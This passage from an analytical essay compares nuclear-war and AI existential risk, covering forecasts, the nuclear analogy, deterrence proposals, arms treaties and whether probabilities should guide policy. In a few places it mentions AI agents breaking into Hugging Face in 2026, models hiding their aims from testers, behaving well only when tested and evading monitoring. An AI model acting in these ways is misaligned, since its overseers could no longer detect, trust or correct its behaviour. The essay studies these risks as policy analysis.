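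Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

He considers an argument from economics one of the best. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. In the words of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, "Safety is a luxury." Their model gives the annual risk as

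risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of its potential that society chooses to use. Consumption is *A* times *x*. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and let technology double. If people use all of it, their consumption doubles and so does the risk. If they use 70%, they consume 40% more than before at about the same risk. If they use half, they consume as much as before at half the risk. Under suitable conditions, the best policy makes the risk rise at first and then fall quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting.

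Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model blamed the danger on consumption, while pessimists blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this objection because in it the danger grows with technology. Thorstad's other objection, that the result depends on governments choosing good policies, still has force. Each country gets only part of the benefit of a safer world and would rather leave the work to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusions.

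They also argue that halting technology would not make people safe, because the existing dangers would remain. If the world kept reliving the hundred years from 1924, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk is usually above zero. This reasoning suits nuclear war better than AI. If each dangerous invention carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, inventing faster only brings those risks forward.

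Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he says a paper is too short to deal with this argument. That leaves a large gap if AI is the main danger, since the safe arrival of AI is the clearest way for that danger to become small within decades. His doubts are harder to answer for nuclear war. Governments have had 81 years to make the arsenals safe, and nobody has shown that the annual risk is in lasting decline.

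### What would move the estimates

Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, concludes that only removing all nuclear weapons, with safeguards against their return, would eliminate the risk of nuclear war. He expects some help from arms control and from agreements not to attack other countries' nuclear command systems. An early result of the Forecasting Research Institute's study of nuclear experts was a 0.092% annual risk of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. Persbo converts this to one chance in 20 by 2100, although 76 years at that rate come to nearly 7%, or one in 15. Reducing the annual risk to 0.04% would still leave a one in 33 chance by 2100.

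Disarming could itself be dangerous. Scouras warns that smaller arsenals would make the worst wars less deadly but might make war more likely, because deterrence relies on the fear that any nuclear use could end in a holocaust. Anyone who expects disarmament to lower the forecast therefore has to consider the years when states still hold a few weapons, as well as the years after they have given up the last ones.

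The nuclear forecast can rise much faster than it falls. A war over Taiwan or between Russia and NATO, both of which the experts considered, would raise it, and Persbo lists a new nuclear state as another event that would. An actual nuclear war would raise it most. If one happened in 2027, Laplace's rule would put the chance of another within 50 years at 61%. That is above the 55% it gave in 1985, so one war would more than reverse the decline from over four decades of peace.

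For AI, the transition model separates the changes that affect when superhuman AI arrives from those that affect what happens when it does:

| Change | Chance of catastrophe in the next decade |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Arrival becomes more likely, at 30% a year | 9.7% |
| Arrival becomes more dangerous, at 50% | 33% |
| Safety research cuts the danger on arrival to 1% | 0.65% |
| A ban cuts the chance of arrival to 0.1% a year | 0.1% |
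| The ban and the safety research together | 0.01% |

Faster progress alone cannot push this forecast above 10%, because the probability of arrival cannot exceed 100%. Evidence about the danger on arrival could push the forecast past 10%. Signs that capable models hide their aims from testers would raise it, and a reliable way to detect hidden aims, which researchers still lack, could lower it.

A ban gives the lowest forecast of any single change in the table, but only while governments enforce it. If it collapsed after 30 years and nobody had made AI safer in the meantime, the forecast for the next decade would return to 6.5%.

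## Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

People who want to ban superhuman AI or put it under international control often point to nuclear weapons, which states have counted, inspected and not used in war since 1945. Critics reply that AI is too different for that history to help.

The nuclear analogy rests on two premises, that some feature of nuclear weapons explains a fact about them and that AI shares this feature. For example, inspectors can find a secret bomb programme because making bomb fuel takes large, unusual facilities. If dangerous AI also needs such facilities, inspection might work for AI. That both technologies could kill a great many people is not enough reason to expect inspection to work, because a pathogen could do the same and someone could grow it in a small laboratory.

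### Rivals in a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest case that AI risk resembles nuclear risk in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to fear that the first country with a superintelligence could dominate the rest. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the AI for the same reason.

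Suppose an official thinks defeat would be half as bad as extinction, and that slowing down would raise the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points. That official should be willing to accept up to a 15% chance of extinction to avoid slowing down.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) divide the danger of an AI race into three risks: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. The nuclear arms race carried the first two risks but not the third, because a warhead cannot take power from the state that built it. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and the United States has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. But China might start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

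The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against the analogy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They leave military AI aside and argue that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power. Countries never raced to build unsafe reactors, because an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens, and public anger held the industry back. This argument is convincing for accidents like a hospital system prescribing the wrong doses, but much less so for an AI that escapes control and copies itself abroad. Even reactor accidents are not always local, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe.

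### Warnings from the inventors

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is at a similar stage. They compare Robert Oppenheimer's misgivings about the bomb to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's misgivings about AI.

Rutherford's mistake shows that leading experts can wrongly dismiss a technology, but experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that never worked. The nuclear scientists who warned about the bomb understood what it could do, but the early nuclear war that many of them expected never came. If Hinton and Bengio resemble them, their warnings deserve more trust on what AI could do than on how governments will respond.

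### What research can settle

Physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands the goals of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today can show whether leaders will start one.

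The distinction is useful, but nuclear war and AI each involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction depends partly on how much soot burning cities produce, which research could settle. Research can't settle now how careful AI companies will be in future, which partly determines whether AI escapes control. A speculative risk can also be large. For example, 2% was a sensible estimate for the asteroid until the new measurements came in.

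James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

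### Uranium and chips

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI chips as they control these materials. Few companies can make the chips, and a model's performance closely tracks the amount of computing used to train it. Governments could license each sale, inspect data centres, and require chips to transmit their approximate location.

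In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium. The main techniques are public, and rival models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run, can match the best models within months. They conclude that restrictions would gain a few months at most and governments should spend that time strengthening hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

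Chips resemble uranium while a company is training a model, but much less once the model exists, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied as many times as there are computers to run it. Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI ability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. If the computing needed halved every year (an invented rate), a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Chip controls could therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but they probably couldn't prevent it for decades.

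### Who makes the decision

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would normally begin with an order from one of their leaders. More people could cause an AI disaster, and some of them might do so by accident. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could help a similar group make something far deadlier.

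Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects, in 37 countries, that aimed to build AI with general human abilities. They warn that the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If nine groups each independently have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 9%. With 72 groups, it is 52%. Only a few companies are close to building the most advanced AI, so nine may be the more realistic number for now. The number will grow if the technology gets cheaper.

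### Can AI be deterred?

Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power can destroy its enemy even after suffering a first strike, so neither dares to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state seemed close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly damaging the training process, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Because states would expect this, they would not try to build such a system. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and very expensive to bury.

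A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to threaten to attack first, over a project that may look like ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something apparently harmless, and they are not sure that cyberattacks would do enough damage. They find an attack more plausible if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed, but an attack at that point might come too late and could start a nuclear war.

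MAIM is a way to deter governments. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, asks whether anyone could deter the AI itself. Nuclear deterrence works because each country's cities and people are vulnerable to retaliation, but a misaligned AI has no territory or population to lose. A threat to switch it off would deter it only if it expected to be punished and cared about continuing to exist. Gunitsky suspects that at least some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 expected no punishment.

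He prefers a comparison with civilian control of the military. A government needs a strong army, but the same strength would let the army seize power. Some autocrats protect themselves by splitting up commands and restricting the flow of information, which also makes their armies fight worse. Similarly, confining an AI limits its access and so reduces the useful work it can do. This analogy fits the relationship between people and AI better than nuclear deterrence does, but it is imperfect because officers obey partly out of fear of punishment.

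### Counting missiles and inspecting computers

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count warheads. Satellites can also find large data centres, but a photograph does not show what the computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, each conclude that it was ahead, and both go to war expecting to win.

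Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project breaks an agreement, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They accept that this is speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if they made the agreement because they don't trust advanced AI.

### Useful to civilians

A fairly clear boundary separates the peaceful uses of nuclear technology from bombs. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such boundary, because the harm often depends on context that the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud.

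AI has many uses, so restricting it means giving up more than restricting bomb fuel does. Partly for this reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" for policy. This is a strong argument against broad restrictions on AI, but a weaker one against limiting only the few largest training projects, since people could keep using existing models.

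### Would there be a warning?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world what nuclear weapons do while only a few existed. Researchers disagree about whether AI will give a similar warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Developers could not safely rehearse the later stages of that process, and might have only one chance to get it right.

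The break-ins of 2026 support both sides. They were a warning well before any catastrophe, but Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem before release. Early failures are useful only if developers notice them and fix the cause, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well until it is in use.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and that comparing it to a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The comparison to nuclear winter fits the fear of a gradual loss of control, but it is not reassuring, because scientists did not seriously study nuclear winter until the 1980s, when the arsenals were close to their peak.

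### The treaties and their AI counterparts

On June 14, 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*). Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would control uranium mines and the plants that make bomb fuel. No country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first and refused to give up its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

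The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was far more successful. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003.

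From 1972 the two superpowers also signed treaties to limit their own arsenals. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, although the end of the Cold War caused much of that decline. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no limit on the two countries' long-range weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

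When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that statement does not limit any warheads.

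| Purpose | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Put the technology under one international owner | Baruch Plan, which failed | Proposals only |
| Stop it from spreading | Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections | American export controls on chips, which Washington has partly relaxed |
| Limit the leading powers | Treaties from 1972; no US-Russian limits since February 2026 | No treaty |
| Make civilian use safe | National regulators and IAEA standards | National rules and the European Union's AI Act |

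Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an AI agency on the scale of the IAEA. But the IAEA's inspectors rely on scarce material and a clear difference between civilian and military fuel. AI has no such clear difference, and any scarcity in its inputs would be temporary. OpenAI's *International Security* compares the present to the start of the Cold War, after which building a new security order took decades and a great deal of luck. The superpowers did not cap their missiles until 27 years after Hiroshima. If superhuman AI arrives within ten years, governments will have to reach agreements much faster.

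Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why great powers handle such threats badly. Gunitsky, who served on his dissertation committee, explains that by "survival interdependence" Sears meant that each state's survival depends on what the others do, whether or not it realises this. Sears argued that treating such a threat as a matter of national security can make it worse. For example, a state that hurries to build AI for its own protection may increase the danger to everyone, including itself. He proposed "existential security" instead, which puts humanity's survival first.

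The analogy holds well in that a large nuclear war and an escaped superintelligence would both endanger countries that had no part in causing them. A shared interest in survival did not save the Baruch Plan, but narrower cooperation has a better record. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Governments could share methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason, even while competing in everything else, but they would have to make sure that those methods did not also help a rival build more powerful systems.

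### How AI could change the chance of nuclear war

The two dangers also overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI adds new risks and also changes the speed and scale of existing ones and how they interact.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. It could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a state that feared a first strike might let a machine order a launch. AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles. Even if it couldn't, leaders who feared it could might be quicker to fire. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race could also make a war over the island more likely.

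AI could also make nuclear war less likely. It might help monitor arms treaties or give leaders advice less distorted by fear and fatigue. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, an error a better system might have avoided. But Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the alarm, and an officer who had spent years with a more reliable system might have believed it.

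*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would use neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, in their nuclear command systems by 2028. The question counted only cases that became public by 2038, and the median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would do this and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, for a combined probability of 21%. The same forecaster's estimates for China were 70% and 15%, or about 11% combined. Low forecasts may therefore reflect secrecy more than restraint. The forecasters mainly expected limited uses, such as cleaning up noisy signals, rather than machines that decide whether to launch.

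### Counting one war twice

A nuclear war triggered by AI can count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. An example with invented numbers can show how this affects the totals. It uses 1,000 possible versions of the next decade, each with at most one global catastrophe from AI or nuclear weapons.

| What happens | Versions | Nuclear catastrophe? | AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
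| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 30 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear war triggered by AI | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons | 20 | No | Yes |
| No catastrophe from either | 940 | No | No |

The nuclear risk is 4% and the AI risk is 3%. Adding them gives 7%, but only 60 of the 1,000 versions contain a catastrophe, so the true total is 6%. The rule is to add the two risks and subtract the overlap:

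P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) - P(both)

How a forecaster classifies the overlap also affects which danger looks larger. Counting the ten shared cases only as nuclear wars makes the nuclear risk twice the AI risk, at 4% against 2%, while counting them only as AI catastrophes makes the two equal at 3%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how likely every outcome is and still disagree about whether the nuclear risk is greater.

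The table also leaves out wars that AI prevents. Suppose that 45 of the 1,000 versions would have had a nuclear war without AI, and that AI prevents 15 of those wars and triggers 10 others. The total is then 40, as in the table. AI has made nuclear war less likely overall, but a forecaster who looks only at what caused the wars that happened would still attribute a quarter of them to AI.

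## Whether these numbers should guide decisions

Critics think a probability needs much better support before it guides public policy. Anyone can publish a p(doom) of 10% without acting on it, but a government that acted on that number might restrict a technology that more than a billion people use. Some specialists have similar doubts about estimates of the probability of nuclear war.

### The case against AI extinction probabilities

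Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also reject the nuclear analogy, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a probability should therefore guide such policy only if forecasters can justify it to a sceptic, and they think nobody can do this for extinction from AI.

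A car insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

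A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also calculate, partly from nuclear test data, how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and no one has a comparable theory of either.

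The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgement. A good forecasting record might be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person who had predicted elections well would not be believable when forecasting an alien landing. They also argue that a record is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

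The trillion figure is misleading because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event less likely than 1%. The argument about elections and aliens is harder to answer, since skill at forecasting 1,000 other rare events might not carry over to AI.

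Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They don't examine reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

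### A poor conversation starter

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, they would not have known what to build.

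A p(doom) estimate has the same weakness. One person who gives 10% may fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, while another who gives 10% may fear a takeover by a superintelligence. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help protect against the pathogen but might do little to prevent the takeover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Harford, also dislikes the term "p(doom)". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his complaint that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". He would rather know the chance of doom given a particular action. A single p(doom) combines the danger with the precautions the speaker expects people to take. Someone might put the risk from an asteroid near zero because they expect a space agency to deflect it, but that estimate would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection mission.

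Harford also worries that AI forecasts distract people from other dangers, including nuclear war. Still, asking two people for a rough p(doom) quickly shows whether one is at 0.01% and the other at 50%, and people that far apart will probably disagree about policy. It is a reasonable first question if the second is what they expect to happen.

### Risk and uncertainty

Peter Scoblic raised the idea of Knightian uncertainty in the dispute over the London forecast. It differs from risk, where people can work out the chances from a known process or from statistics, as a casino owner can. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect saying that extinction from AI is a case of uncertainty, not risk.

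Scoblic put nuclear war there too, calling it "pretty close to a definitional example" in a comment posted by the forum user Jhrosenberg. If uncertainty disqualifies a probability from use in policy, it also disqualifies most nuclear estimates. Governments still have to decide how many weapons to keep and how quickly to be able to launch them.

Scoblic gave estimates anyway. He thought breaking the problem into pieces moves it closer to measurable risk, because some pieces, such as conventional wars, have a historical record. This approach works less well for AI, where only the early steps have much evidence. The two dangers differ in degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reference classes are also a matter of degree.

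### The meaning of "a fair chance"

Officials who avoid numbers have to describe probabilities in words. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a CIA plan to invade Cuba and topple Fidel Castro's government. In their evaluation, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success".

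The Joint Chiefs meant three chances in ten by "a fair chance", according to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, a report of a lecture by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that senior officials repeatedly cited the phrase while debating whether to go ahead. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. A typical reader would therefore have thought success twice as likely as the Joint Chiefs did.

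The invasion took place at the Bay of Pigs that April and failed within days. Kennedy might have approved it even at 30%, but he would have known that his military advisers expected it to fail.

Numbers can confuse leaders as well. In 2011 American analysts put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that such a range can always be condensed into one number. For example, a president who gave equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% should act on their average, 65%.

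The spread still matters if the decision can wait. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a week of testing would change that estimate to either 0% or 20%. It should probably run the test before deciding. If no test could change the estimate, the company would gain nothing by waiting.

### Checking the parts

Forecasters can sometimes check part of an estimate without waiting for the disaster. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed.

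The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres had failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the other two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks a proper risk assessment might well have led to Concorde being grounded before the crash.

Nuclear analysts can study crises, false alarms and war games. AI researchers can measure how often agents break out of their test environments or evade monitoring, but they have no past cases to compare these measurements with, since nobody has seen an AI takeover of any kind.

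Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, because people can score their accuracy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that such forecasts show who consistently predicts AI progress well. But the milestones have to be meaningful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

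### What governments do about nuclear risk

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the National Academies study that Congress ordered after Hellman's campaign, gives no probability of nuclear war. It concludes that there is little direct evidence to base one on, and that analysts often have only expert opinion. It calls the policy relevance of an overall risk estimate "unclear" and stresses that decisions also depend on how much risk leaders are willing to take, which no analysis can determine.

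The National Academies committee thought that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful than estimating the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking missiles off high alert would cut the annual chance of accidental war from 0.3% to 0.1% but raise the chance of a surprise attack from 0.05% to 0.15%. The total would fall from 0.35% to 0.25%. Taking the missiles off alert would still be safer if all four numbers were ten times too high, but it would be more dangerous if only the accident figures were ten times too high.

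Because of trade-offs like this, Baum's *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018) suggests that quantified risk should be central to decisions about disarmament and alert levels. In practice it rarely is. The National Academies committee's second report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), drew on seven months of classified meetings and found few attempts in the American government to assess the overall risk.

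The Department of Homeland Security calculates probabilities for nuclear terrorism, but a National Academies committee could not tell how the results guide strategy. For nuclear war, the military's Strategic Command has a qualitative tool called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure, which leaves out accidental launches. Analysts update it daily, and officers briefed the president on it at least twice early in the Russia-Ukraine crisis. More often, according to the committee, officials rely on their own reading of intelligence reports, or plan for the worst case or the most likely one.

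The Pentagon's estimates of the consequences are also incomplete, because its models cover blast and some fallout but not the effects on climate. In the largest war that Lili Xia's team simulated, far more people ran out of food than died in the attacks, so a model without climate effects would leave out most of the deaths.

Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, observes that supporters of missile defence and supporters of deep cuts in arsenals both rely on the intuitive judgement that deterrence is unreliable. Even if the two groups agreed on the probability of war, that would not settle their argument.

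Having a number also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. An estimate available from 2007 was that a disastrous tsunami would strike the Fukushima nuclear plant about once in 1,000 years or less often. At 0.1% a year, the highest rate in that estimate, the chance over 40 years is about 4%. The National Academies committee says that the government and the plant's owner did not communicate the risk clearly, and that emergency preparations were poor when the tsunami hit in 2011.

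### Expected loss

The standard way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by the size of the loss. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people has an expected loss of 80 million lives.

Suppose a $10 billion research programme would lower that chance from 1% to 0.99%. On average it would save 800,000 lives, at $12,500 each. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard the programme would be well worth funding. It would still be worth funding if the original risk were only about 0.001%, as long as it removed one hundredth of that risk.

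A government that rejects the programme has therefore made a judgement about probability, whether or not it puts a number on the risk. It is acting as if the risk were below about 0.001%, or as if the research would not work.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed billions could seem to justify stopping AI development, so they worry that a baseless estimate of 1% could do great harm. They want policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. The reader who objected that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low added that the policies should also be beneficial if it is high.

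### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected loss gives strange results when the possible loss is vast. Suppose extinction would prevent ten million billion future lives. Even a one in a trillion chance of extinction would then have an expected loss of 10,000 lives. By this reasoning, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can argue for spending money to prevent it, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

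Treating very small probabilities as zero can lead people to ignore a risk that adds up over time. The French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000 in the 18th century. A nuclear war with a 0.1% annual probability has only about a one in 365,000 chance of starting on any given day, so someone who applied Buffon's limit each day would never take precautions against it.

Another option is to cap the loss. If the cap is the eight billion people alive today, a one in a trillion chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.008 lives and no longer dominates the decision. But this cap gives no weight to people not yet born, which many people who worry about extinction would not accept. A higher cap would give future generations some weight, but any particular cap is hard to justify.

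A third answer is that remote possibilities can count both for and against a precaution. A ban on AI might prevent a one-in-a-trillion disaster, or it might prevent the invention of something that would have stopped one. With probabilities that small, nobody has good evidence about which is more likely, so neither possibility should decide whether to ban AI. This answer seems the most useful in practice because it leads people to look for evidence about what a precaution would do.

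None of these answers justifies ignoring a 1% risk. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that in any one year. The main dispute about AI is whether the evidence supports 1% or something closer to one in a million.

### How much risk is acceptable

Engineers often work to a numerical limit. Under American and European rules, any single failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. With more than 400 reactors worldwide, that benchmark would still allow an accident about every 25 years, which would be unacceptable if each accident could end civilisation.

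Hellman thinks a one in 100 million annual chance of nuclear war would be acceptable, since that is about the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact. At 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. These figures are so far apart that an estimate of the annual risk could be wrong by a factor of ten and still show whether the risk is acceptable by his standard.

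In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman used a limit from a 1957 report by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. Under this limit, the expected deaths from an accidental nuclear explosion could not exceed the number of Americans killed by natural disasters each year. Applied to full-scale nuclear war, the limit allows a probability of about 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years. This would be the result, for example, if disasters killed 1,000 people a year and a war would kill 200 million. Hellman estimates that the risk is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the limit allows.

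The same rule can set a limit for the whole world. If natural disasters kill about 50,000 people a year, the limit is a 0.0006% annual chance of an event that kills everyone and a 0.006% annual chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate | Annual equivalent | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.005% | 8 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts in 2022 | 0.04% | 60 |
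| Extinction from AI, Hubinger | 1.05% | 1,700 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.05% | 8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts in 2022 | 0.11% | 17 |

The superforecasters' estimates exceed the limit by about the same factor for both dangers. Vasco Grilo's estimate for extinction from nuclear war is one of the few below the limit, at less than a ten-thousandth of it.

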